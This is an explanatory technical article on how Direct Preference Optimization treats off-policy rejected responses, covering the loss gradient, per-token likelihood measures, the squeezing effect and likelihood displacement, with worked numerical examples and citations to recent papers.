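# Off-policy negative examples in DPO training: what they do and why their effect is poorly understood

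## What does DPO do with a rejected response, and when is that response off-policy?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a better one (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response). Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then optimises the language model against those scores. DPO is easier to try because it needs no scoring model and no new text from the language model during training. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that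 used DPO or a variant of it.

A rejected response is also called a negative example, or just a negative. Several recent recipes take negatives from a different, weaker model. Whether a stronger model can learn anything from these responses depends on what DPO does with them.

### From tokens to responses

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The sampling program draws a token, appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the draw is a special end marker. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, write out as

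$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(\text{end} \mid y, x)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $y_{<t}$ the part of the response before token $t$. The letter π stands for the policy, a word from reinforcement learning that here means the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

A product of hundreds of numbers below one is awkward to handle, so practitioners take its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. This sum is the response's log-probability, measured in nats. A token with probability 0.5 contributes about −0.7 nats, and a token with probability 0.01 contributes about −4.6.

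Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to use this quantity. The trainer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model's weights to raise the log-probability of those responses. Because SFT treats everything in its data as text to imitate, it has no way to mark a response as one to avoid. Amini and colleagues also point out that its objective does not distinguish major errors from minor ones. DPO usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, and adds rejected responses as examples of what to avoid.

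### The loss and its gradient

Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which the SFT model produces two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. DPO then measures every change in likelihood against the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO.

The loss comes out of a short derivation. RLHF looks for the policy that earns the highest reward, minus a penalty, beta times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model). The best policy for that goal has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and rescales so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives beta times the log-ratio of policy to reference model, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues then assume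 the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a labeller prefers one response to another is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, of the difference between their rewards. Both responses share a prompt, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is the margin,

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]$$

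with $y_c$ for the chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected response, and the loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. In words, the margin is beta times the difference between how far the chosen and the rejected log-probability have moved since DPO began. The loss falls as the margin grows.

To reduce the loss, a training step moves the model's weights in the direction

$$\beta \cdot \sigma(-m) \cdot \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

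The bracket gives the direction of the update. Its first term is the one SFT on the chosen response would use, and its second is the SFT term for the rejected response with the sign flipped. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO loss in the same way, into a positive and a negative half with equal weight. In any given step, the chosen and rejected responses therefore get the same multiplier.

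That multiplier includes $\sigma(-m)$, the loss weight. It starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows (about 0.12 at a margin of 2, about 0.02 at a margin of 4). If the margin turns negative, the weight rises towards one. Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline that raised the log-probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones, with no weight and no reference model. On a summarisation task, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" indefinitely. They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood, which is plausible because a log-probability has no lower bound.

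Beta appears twice in the gradient. The beta in front only rescales the step, and an optimiser such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, largely cancels a constant rescaling. The beta inside the margin matters more, because it sets how far apart a pair must move before its gradient becomes small. At Rafailov and colleagues' default of 0.1, a margin of 2 requires 20 nats of separation between the two responses. For a pair of 500-token responses, that is only 0.04 nats per token if all the change is in the rejected response's log-probability. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues set beta to 0.01, where the same margin requires 200 nats. This explains Lambert's rule of thumb in *Lecture 6* that a large beta keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small beta lets it move further away and possibly over-optimise.

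Two features of the formula matter for everything that follows. One is that only the difference between the two log-ratios counts, so the loss can fall while the chosen response itself becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response falls faster. The other is that the loss weight contains no term for how likely the rejected response is in absolute terms. Before the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, the margin is zero, and every pair in the dataset gets a weight of exactly one half. A negative that the model might well have produced and a negative in a style utterly foreign to it start out level. (The gradient inside the bracket could still be small for a foreign negative, which is a separate question.)

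### On-policy and off-policy

A response is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained or a very recent version of it. Responses from any other source, such as a bigger or smaller model or a person, are off-policy.

Papers differ somewhat in what they call off-policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls DPO an off-policy method because the current policy no longer generates the responses it trains on. On that strict reading, even a model's own samples become off-policy after the first few updates. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, also class DPO among the methods that draw no new samples, but they distinguish this from what they call the negative gradient, which explicitly lowers the probability of some responses. The distinction is useful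 because DPO can lower the probability of text from any source. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, use the looser sense adopted here, in which DPO can train on either on-policy or off-policy data. Their own off-policy dataset has about 63,000 pairs from models other than the one being trained, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

Each of the two responses in a pair can come from either the model being trained or another source, so there are four combinations. In the original DPO set-up, the model wrote both responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), a study of what a model can learn from responses no better than its own, gives examples of two others. The fourth pairs a human answer with the model's own attempt, as in self-play fine-tuning, which Zhou and colleagues describe.

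| Chosen response comes from | Rejected response comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The model itself | The model answers a question twice and a labeller picks the better answer. |
| The model itself | Another source | Llama 3.1 8B trains on its own answer as chosen and an answer from Llama 3.2 3B as rejected. |
| Another source | The model itself | A human-written answer is chosen and the model's own attempt is rejected. |
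| Another source | Another source | An 8B model trains on an answer from a 3B model as chosen and an answer from a 1.5B model as rejected. |

("3B" means that a model has 3 billion parameters.) In the literature, "off-policy DPO" can mean any of the last three rows, which makes results hard to compare. An experiment that replaces both the chosen and the rejected response with another model's cannot isolate the effect of the off-policy negative.

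### Source, likelihood and quality

"Off-policy" describes where a response came from. The model being trained might still write an off-policy response, and a response it would never write can still be good, though people often assume otherwise.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model in training answers correctly nine times in ten. If it answers 398, that response is on-policy, fairly likely, and wrong. A much weaker model might answer just "408". That response is off-policy and correct, and it may well be the most likely answer under the model in training too. A third response might reach 408 through two pages of correct working in Latin. That answer is good, but the model in training would hardly ever produce it.

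In real data, too, the rejected response is sometimes the better one. Geng and colleagues used model size as a proxy for quality and always labelled the smaller model's response as rejected, though they acknowledge that it is better on some prompts. Amini and colleagues stress that the DPO loss uses only the order of a pair and ignores how much better the chosen response is, so it treats mislabelled pairs and near-ties the same way as pairs with a huge gap in quality.

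A response's likelihood under a model also does not reliably indicate whether that model produced it. When Zhou and colleagues sampled responses from a 7B model and scored them with that same model, the scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. On prompts with many acceptable continuations, a model spreads its probability thinly, so even its own answers score low.

### How to measure how unlikely a response is

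The intuition that off-policy negatives should have little effect assumes that they are improbable under the policy. The obvious measure of this, the probability of the whole response, is close to useless.

Suppose the model samples a 500-token response with an average negative log-probability of 0.5 nats per token. This figure is illustrative, but it describes a confident model, since the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.61. The response's log-probability is −250, so its probability is $e^{-250}$, or roughly one in $10^{109}$. The model will almost certainly never produce that exact response again, and the same is true of nearly every long response it produces, including the very good ones. A low probability therefore doesn't by itself make a response useless as a negative. If it did, on-policy negatives would be useless too, and so would most of preference training.

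Whole-response probability is also a poor way to rank responses. A clumsy 100-token answer from another model, at 1.5 nats a token, has probability $e^{-150}$. It is about $10^{43}$ times more probable than the model's own 500-token answer, only because it is shorter.

Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length fixes this. The average per token is −0.5 for the model's own answer and −1.5 for the foreign one, which puts them in the right order. Zhou and colleagues had the same problem with the raw products they wanted to use as weights, which were "exceedingly small" and varied widely between pairs. Their method, WPO, takes the exponential of this average for each response and multiplies the pair's DPO loss by both, so pairs far from the current policy count for less. In the example, the two answers would contribute factors of 0.61 and 0.22.

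The average negative log-probability per token still needs a baseline, because on some prompts the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If the model splits its probability equally among ten tokens at some position, each has a negative log-probability of 2.3 nats, which doesn't indicate that it is off-policy. One of WPO's corrections divides each token's probability by that of the most likely token at the same position, so all ten get a value of 1. The version Zhou and colleagues chose divides instead by the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that position. A simpler check is to sample some responses from the model on the same prompt and measure how much higher the rejected response's average negative log-probability per token is than theirs.

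*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that WPO's weight is a reasonable heuristic but not a proper correction, which would need the ratio between the current policy's probability for a response and that of the policy that generated it. This seems right in theory, but it matters less if the weight is only meant to indicate how off-policy a response is, and WPO still improved on plain DPO in that paper's experiments.

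The per-token average can also hide a single very unlikely token. In a 500-token proof, one token with a log-probability of −15 nats lowers the average by only about 0.03 nats, even though that token may be the whole reason the proof is wrong.

For many purposes, how often the model shows a class of behaviour, such as ending with a wrong number, breaking off halfway, or repeating itself, is a better measure than the probability of a single response. Each wrong answer may have a probability near $10^{-100}$ even though wrong answers make up a twentieth of the model's responses. An off-policy negative can therefore be an unlikely response and still belong to a common class. To estimate the rate of a behaviour, one can sample, say, a thousand responses and count how many show it. If none do, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, and it makes sense to call the behaviour rare.

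*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly released family of models, found that SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B lowered scores on every evaluation, but that DPO with those responses as chosen and responses from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B as rejected brought strong gains in mathematics and code. It is puzzling that pushing a model away from the weaker model's text helps so much, because penalising text that a model would rarely write should change almost nothing.

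## Is the gradient from an unlikely rejected response really negligible?

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a trainer really can ignore text that the model rarely writes. The model generates a response $y$, a scoring rule gives it a reward $R(y)$, and training raises or lowers the response's probability accordingly. On average, the update points in the direction

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

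so each response counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose a model breaks off halfway in one answer out of a thousand. In a thousand samples the trainer will find about one such answer to penalise, and the behaviour contributes to the update in that proportion. The penalty also fades by itself, because the model produces fewer broken-off answers as they become less likely. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, give this as the reason why REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this kind, does not run out of control on a model's own samples.

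There is also little to gain directly from removing a rare behaviour. If one answer in a thousand is broken off and earns −1, while every other answer earns +1, eliminating broken-off answers raises the average reward by only 0.002. This limit doesn't depend on the training algorithm, so it applies to DPO as well. If DPO with very unlikely negatives brings large gains, they must come from changes in the model's other responses, and the gradient must be big enough to cause those changes.

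### One token position

DPO's gradient lacks the factor $\pi(y \mid x)$, so the dataset alone determines how often the model trains on a given kind of response. If 10,000 pairs have a rejected response that breaks off halfway, the model trains on all of them in every pass through the data. If the model generated 10,000 responses itself, about ten would break off halfway.

The remaining question is how large the log-probability gradient is for an unlikely response. In a simple example with one position and a vocabulary of four tokens, the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.70 (A), 0.25 (B), 0.049 (C) and 0.001 (D). The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token itself is one minus its probability, and the entry for every other token is minus that token's probability. The gradient for D is therefore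 (−0.70, −0.25, −0.049, 0.999), which has length 1.25. The gradient for A is (0.30, −0.25, −0.049, −0.001), which has length 0.39.

| Token | Probability | Length of log-probability gradient | Length × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.049 | 1.21 | 0.059 |
| D | 0.001 | 1.25 | 0.0012 |

In DPO, each time D appears in a rejected response, it contributes a gradient about three times as long as A would (third column). In on-policy sampling, D contributes about 220 times less than A on average (last column), so the intuition that rare text contributes a negligible gradient is right for on-policy sampling but not for DPO.

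The pattern arises because a token's log-probability can hardly rise further when its probability is near one, so small changes in the logits barely affect it, whereas an unlikely token's log-probability changes almost one for one with its own logit.

### Two derivatives that are easy to confuse

The last column of the table is also the length of the gradient of the probability itself, because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Papers disagree about unlikely negatives partly because they take gradients of different quantities.

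*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It describes the penalty on a wrong token by differentiating the token's probability, so the effect on any alternative token is proportional to the product of the two tokens' probabilities. This formula is fine for its purpose, which is to compare how much each alternative gains from a penalty on the same wrong token. It doesn't show that penalties on unlikely tokens are weak, even though it gives an effect near zero for D, because the training objective divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it. At the first step, dividing by 0.001 cancels the 0.001 in the derivative, which leaves the ordinary log-probability gradient.

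In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to each response's probability and find that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the gradient with respect to that probability goes to infinity, while the gradient with respect to the chosen response's probability goes to zero. They conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses.

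However, a training step changes probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting the weights that determine the logits. The chain rule therefore multiplies Yan and colleagues' infinite derivative by the rejected response's vanishing probability. The product is exactly beta times the loss weight, and the same calculation for the chosen response gives the same number with the opposite sign. The derivative is infinite only because it is taken with respect to the probability. Chosen probabilities do fall in many DPO runs, including those of Yan and colleagues, but the infinite derivative does not explain why.

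### From the logits to the whole network

A large gradient at the logits could in principle shrink as it passes back through the layers. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the size of a single token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of one minus the token's probability. The proof assumes fixed limits on how much each layer can shrink or stretch a signal. Those limits multiply across dozens of layers, so the two bounds may be very far apart, and the theorem alone is weak evidence that the gradient stays large.

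Yang and colleagues' measurements are more convincing. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The length of a token's gradient over all the model's weights was roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability. Updating the model on only the tokens with probability below 0.25 closely reproduced the changes in token probabilities from a full update, while updating it on only the tokens above 0.75 gave a very different pattern. The probabilities of likely tokens even changed more when the update excluded those tokens than when it used only them.

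*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Tokens with probability below 0.2 produced a gradient about four times as long as the full gradient, while tokens above 0.8 produced one half as long as the full gradient. One group's gradient can be longer than the full gradient because gradients from different tokens partly cancel when added, and averaging each group over its own tokens would have a similar effect. The gradient from the unlikely tokens was also closer in direction to the full update, at an angle of 28 degrees, compared with 43 degrees for the likely tokens.

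Both studies concern reinforcement learning, where unlikely tokens are rare because the model has to sample them. The log-probability gradient of a given token in a given context is the same in DPO, and a dataset of another model's responses can contain far more unlikely tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses off-policy DPO and traces some of its unexpected behaviour to large negative gradients where the model has low confidence.

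### A few surprising tokens in predictable text

A competent model can usually predict parts of another model's response, because much of any answer consists of grammar, words copied from the question and steps that follow from the previous line.

Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the reference solutions to 1,000 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and checked how the model ranked the actual next token at each position. Although the model had not written the solutions, that token was its top prediction 84% of the time and among its top eight 97% of the time. This is only a rough guide to negatives from weaker models. MATH is public, so the model may have seen some of the solutions in training, and a top prediction can still have a probability of only 0.3.

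Suppose a rejected response has 500 tokens, 420 with probability 0.95 and 80 with probability 0.01. Its average negative log-probability is about 0.8 nats per token. If we approximate each token's gradient length as one minus its probability, the 80 unlikely tokens account for about four fifths of the sum of these lengths, though they are 16% of the text.

The chosen response also matters, because the DPO gradient subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen response's. If both responses start with the same words, the gradients for those words are identical and cancel exactly. Cancellation first fails at the token where the responses diverge. After that, the same word can appear in both responses, but the contexts differ, so any cancellation is only partial.

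The size of a token's gradient doesn't indicate whether the token is a mistake. A surprising token might be the wrong digit in a calculation or part of an odd phrase that the weaker model often uses to start a paragraph. If both have probability 0.01, they receive gradients of about the same size. A large gradient from an off-policy negative could therefore teach the model mostly about style.

### How the gradient can vanish

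The gradient can still become negligible through the loss weight, which starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the margin grows.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 50 nats while the chosen response's has not changed. The margin is then 5 and the loss weight is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller than at the start. A fall of 50 nats could come from just ten conspicuous tokens that lose 5 nats each.

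Unlikely negatives may well reach this point sooner than others, since a foreign style gives the model an easy way to separate the pair. But the gradient shrinks because of the separation, and an unlikely negative can be hard to separate from the chosen response. For example, a weaker model's proof might differ from the chosen one in a single wrong step, so anything that lowers its probability tends to lower the chosen proof's too. Conversely, a negative that the model often writes can lose its gradient quickly if it is easy to tell apart from the chosen response.

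The gradient term for the chosen response has the same weight, so in the example it also becomes 75 times smaller. The model therefore soon stops learning from a pair with a very easy negative, even if it could still have learned from the chosen response. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, treat this as a separate problem.

How far DPO separates chosen from rejected responses in real runs depends heavily on the model. Mouiche and Bahi trained several models with DPO on Anthropic-HH, a public set of conversations with human preference labels, and measured log-probabilities on held-out pairs. For Pythia-410M, a small model, the log-probabilities of rejected responses fell by 26.35 nats and those of chosen responses by 11.90. At a beta of 0.1, that separation would give a loss weight of 0.19. For LLaMA-7B, the falls were 0.88 and 0.06 nats, which would leave the weight at 0.48,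 close to its starting value of 0.5. Separation is probably greater on the training pairs, because training lasted five or six epochs. Still, these results are not evidence that the gradient generally disappears.

In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a paper on models that take both images and text, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss weight falls too slowly for "moderately easy" negatives. These are pairs whose weight is between 0.2 and 0.01, so their gradients are 2.5 to 50 times smaller than at the start of training. Each pair has much less effect than it did at the start, but a dataset may contain very many such pairs, and their combined effect could be considerable.

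Some evidence suggests that the rejected half of the gradient still has an effect late in training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* measured whether earlier updates had pushed a model towards the answers it gave after DPO, separately for the chosen and rejected halves of the gradient. On prompts from a different dataset, the rejected half of Pythia-2.8B's gradient at first pushed away from the final answers and later pushed towards them, which would be hard to explain if the gradient from rejected responses had already vanished. On prompts like those in training, the rejected half had no clear effect of this kind.

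### An algorithm in which the intuition holds

Without the loss weight, the missing probability factor can keep training from converging. Le Roux and colleagues consider the ordinary REINFORCE update applied to a fixed set of responses. A wrong answer stays in the dataset however unlikely it becomes, and each pass lowers its log-probability further. The objective therefore has no optimum, and the logits can go to minus infinity.

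Their remedy, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), leaves good responses at full weight and multiplies the gradient of each bad response by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the probability that the response had under the model that wrote it. As the current model's probability falls below that value, the weight falls in proportion and the push fades. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the weight must be free to go all the way to zero. With any positive minimum, the objective is unbounded again.

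TOPR's weight and DPO's loss weight both shrink as the model being trained makes the rejected response less likely, but at very different rates. The table compares them for a rejected response that came from the reference model, assuming the chosen response's probability does not change.

| Fall in rejected log-probability | TOPR weight | DPO loss weight, beta 0.1 | DPO loss weight, beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
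| 0 nats | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 nats | 0.0067 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 20 nats | 0.000000002 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 50 nats | about 10⁻²² | 0.0067 | 0.38 |

At a beta of 0.1, DPO needs ten times as large a fall as TOPR to reach a weight of 0.0067.

Le Roux and colleagues tested the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They sampled 16 solutions to each training problem from Llama 3 8B, then trained the model on them with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first but then degraded it until nearly all its answers were malformed. DPO remained stable and did well, but TOPR reached clearly higher accuracy.

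The bad answers helped in this experiment. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR on the full set. Accuracy peaked when correct solutions made up about 10 to 20% of the effective training data. Arnal and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about negatives. Their analysis in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* favours giving more weight to good responses than to bad ones when the data are off-policy.

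The negatives in the GSM8K experiment came from the model itself at the start of training, so their TOPR weight began at one. Suppose instead that a weaker model wrote a 500-token response, with an average negative log-probability of 0.5 nats per token under the weaker model and 1.5 under the model in training. The ratio is then $e^{-500}$ before the first step, so the response has practically no effect under TOPR. The intuition that unlikely negatives do nothing is therefore right for TOPR. DPO doesn't use the probability under the model that wrote the response, so the same response starts at the usual weight of one half.

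### Damping unlikely negatives in DPO

If unlikely negatives had a negligible gradient in DPO, weakening it further should make no difference. Mouiche and Bahi's method effectively tests this. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate, a number between zero and one that shrinks when the response is improbable under the current model. One version uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities and takes effect around 0.10. The other uses the least likely tenth of the tokens.

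On Pythia-410M, the gate reduced the fall in the rejected log-probability from 26 nats to about 7. The chosen log-probability, which fell by 12 nats under plain DPO, rose by a little over 1. The version based on the least likely tokens achieved this even though its gate never goes below 0.44. Some of the change in the chosen responses is indirect, because the gate also makes the margin smaller and so keeps the loss weight higher for longer. But this indirect effect could only happen if the gradient from the rejected response was substantial before the gate reduced it.

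It is less clear that the damping produces a better model. Mouiche and Bahi had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compare answers to only 30 prompts, and the gated models won 52 to 69% of the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues scale down improbable negatives in a similar way, and their model scored 142.6 on a standard image-captioning test, against 136.9 for plain DPO, though they also changed the SFT stage before DPO. If these gains hold up, they cast doubt on recipes that take negatives from weaker models, since they suggest that the push from very unlikely text is strong and often harmful.

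## Where does the probability go when an unlikely response is pushed down?

An unlikely rejected response produces a large gradient but has almost no probability to lose, so most of the change in probability has to happen among the other responses. In the four-token example, a gradient step of size 1 that lowers D's log-probability adds 0.70 to A's logit, 0.25 to B's and 0.049 to C's, and subtracts 0.999 from D's. Applying the softmax to the new logits gives the following probabilities.

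| Token | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.791 | +0.091 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.180 | −0.070 |
| C | 0.049 | 0.029 | −0.020 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.0002 | −0.0008 |

Less than 1% of the probability A gained came from D. The rest came from B and C, although the step targeted only D. The logits of B and C also rose, but by less than A's, and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Real training steps are far smaller, but there are many of them. Two more steps of the same size against D would leave A at 0.94 and B at 0.05.

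If the step lowered D's probability instead of its log-probability, A would gain only about 0.0001, which fits the intuition that unlikely negatives do nothing.

### The squeezing effect

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this pattern the squeezing effect. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains it using the softmax denominator, the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Training can make D less likely by lowering D's logit or by raising the denominator. A supplies 70% of the denominator, so raising A's logit is the most efficient way to raise the denominator.

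Any such step lowers the probability of the penalised token and raises that of the most likely other token. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the shape of the distribution. For a small step, a token other than D gains only if its probability exceeds a threshold, which is the sum of all the tokens' squared probabilities, minus D's probability. The threshold here is 0.554, and only A exceeds it. If A, B and C had about a third each, they would stay equal and share the tiny amount that D loses. If A already had 0.999, it could gain at most another 0.001. Squeezing therefore matters most when the model has a clear favourite but still gives substantial probability to other tokens.

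The thesis also lists two trends for less likely negatives: the other tokens lose more probability, and the favourite gains more. The four-token example agrees with the first trend but not the second. If the step penalises B instead of the less likely D, A rises further, to 0.892, but about nine tenths of that gain comes from B, and C falls only to 0.033. Penalising D raises A less, and nearly all of A's gain comes from tokens the step was not meant to penalise.

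Unlikely negatives also have similar side effects. For every token except the penalised one, the step raises the logit by the probability that the model already gives that token. This increase is the same whichever unlikely token is penalised, so penalising any of a thousand different unlikely tokens at this position would push A up in the same way.

### Adding a chosen response

DPO never applies the negative alone. Suppose B is the chosen token at the same position.

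| Update | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| Raise B | 0.376 | 0.572 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Raise B and lower D | 0.490 | 0.476 | 0.034 | 0.0003 |

Raising B's log-probability adds 1 to B's logit and subtracts each token's probability from that token's logit. Lowering D's subtracts 1 from D's logit and adds the same probabilities back. The probability terms cancel, leaving only +1 for B and −1 for D. This removes the downward push on A, which was responsible for much of B's rise in probability, so the negative example makes learning B slower.

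The opposite happens if the model already prefers the chosen token. Raising A alone increases its probability from 0.70 to 0.796, and lowering D as well increases it to 0.864. In this simple example, an unlikely negative speeds up learning where the chosen response matches the model's top choice and slows it down where it doesn't.

In this model, the chosen token always gains probability because its logit is the only one that rises. But chosen responses lose probability in many real DPO runs, so this model must omit something important.

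The softmax terms cancel only up to and including the first token where the two responses differ, because after it they no longer share the same preceding text. Suppose the chosen response begins "The product is" and the rejected one begins "ok so basicly". After that opening, every penalty on the rejected response applies in a context that the model hardly ever reaches. Squeezing may well occur there, but directly it only makes the model more certain how a text beginning "ok so basicly" continues. It can affect the model's usual answers only through parameters that both contexts share.

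### How an update in one context affects another

Ren and Sutherland give a formula for this. If training takes a step on response $y_u$ in context $x_u$, the log-probabilities of all next tokens in some other context $x_o$ change by

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) = -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the last term is negligible for small steps.

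$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits for the context being trained on. For SFT, it is the model's probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the target token. DPO has one such gradient for each response, with opposite signs and the usual loss weight.

$\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the two contexts are connected through the network. It has an entry for each pair of logits, one from each context, and the entry is the inner product of their gradients over all the model's weights. If the same weights control both logits, the entry is large. (Its technical name is the empirical neural tangent kernel.)

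$\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the softmax. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, writes it as $I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$. Multiplying by this matrix subtracts the probability-weighted average logit change from every logit change, because raising all logits equally does not change the probabilities.

In the four-token example, the two contexts are the same and each logit has its own parameter, so $\mathcal{K}$ is the identity matrix. When one context follows "ok so basicly" and the other comes from one of the model's usual answers, $\mathcal{K}$ is probably much smaller but not zero. A dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of pairs whose small effects add up.

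The formula applies directly to a single token, which is why *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses it only for the first token of a response. For longer responses, Ren and Sutherland add up the effects across all token positions. They also mostly reduce $\mathcal{K}$ to a single number for its overall size, but the thesis acknowledges that the full matrix can change an update's direction as well as its strength. A push towards the most likely token in one context could therefore become a push towards something else in another, so the theory alone cannot establish that squeezing spreads from one context to another.

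The thesis tests whether squeezing still occurs when positive and negative updates are combined, using a toy model in which each token depends only on the one before. The vocabulary has 16 tokens, and the positive and negative sequences are both uniformly random. Training on positive sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter, while training on both made them more peaked. The data contained no preference, so the peaks must come from the updates. Ren concludes that positive gradients spread over many tokens, while negative gradients all raise the probability of the same one.

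A simpler explanation may be that the logits drift at random. When training uses only positive sequences, the softmax term pulls down any logit that has grown too large. Adding equally many negative sequences cancels that pull on average, so a few logits end up high by chance. This would produce peaks even if negative gradients had no common direction, and it fits the thesis's remark that the most likely token can change during training.

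### Measurements in language models

The language-model experiments that made squeezing widely known date from 2024 and used small models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. Ren and Sutherland trained these models on 5,000 examples from either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of response, including paraphrases of the chosen response, answers to other prompts and random text.

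As DPO training continued, the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. In a run with ten epochs of SFT followed by DPO, the log-probabilities of most other responses also fell, and much faster than under SFT at the same learning rate. Even random text, which resembled nothing in the training data, quickly became less likely.

Ren and Sutherland found that probability increased for a sequence made of the model's most likely next token at each position, given the prompt and the chosen response up to that point. This sequence is often ungrammatical, and the model would not necessarily generate it. A second sequence, built the same way from the model's predictions after random text, also gained probability.

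These results are decent evidence that the effect spreads between contexts. No training pair contained the random text, so the model's predictions there could change only through shared parameters. The fall in the chosen response's probability is also informative, because Ren and Sutherland expect the response's own gradient to push it up more strongly than its paired rejected response pushes it down. They attribute the fall to the combined effect of the negatives from all the other prompts, which is plausible, but they infer this from the curves and did not measure the separate contributions.

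In Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run with Pythia-410M, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 12 nats and that of rejected responses fell by 26. The most likely responses rose by 5.85 nats, which made them about 350 times more probable. Unrelated responses fell about as much as the rejected ones, by 24.76 nats according to the paper's text or 27.55 according to its results table.

The results differed in other models. The chosen log-probability fell by 6.24 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but hardly changed in LLaMA-7B, where it rose by 1.13 nats on UltraFeedback. So two models of the same size can differ widely on the same data, and squeezing that is severe in a 410M model may be negligible in the larger models people want to improve.

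### When the chosen response loses

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for runs in which the preference loss falls but so does the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The term is better kept separate from squeezing, although some papers treat them as synonyms. Squeezing predicts that the most likely response gains probability, but Razin and colleagues found cases where the chosen response was the most likely one and still lost probability.

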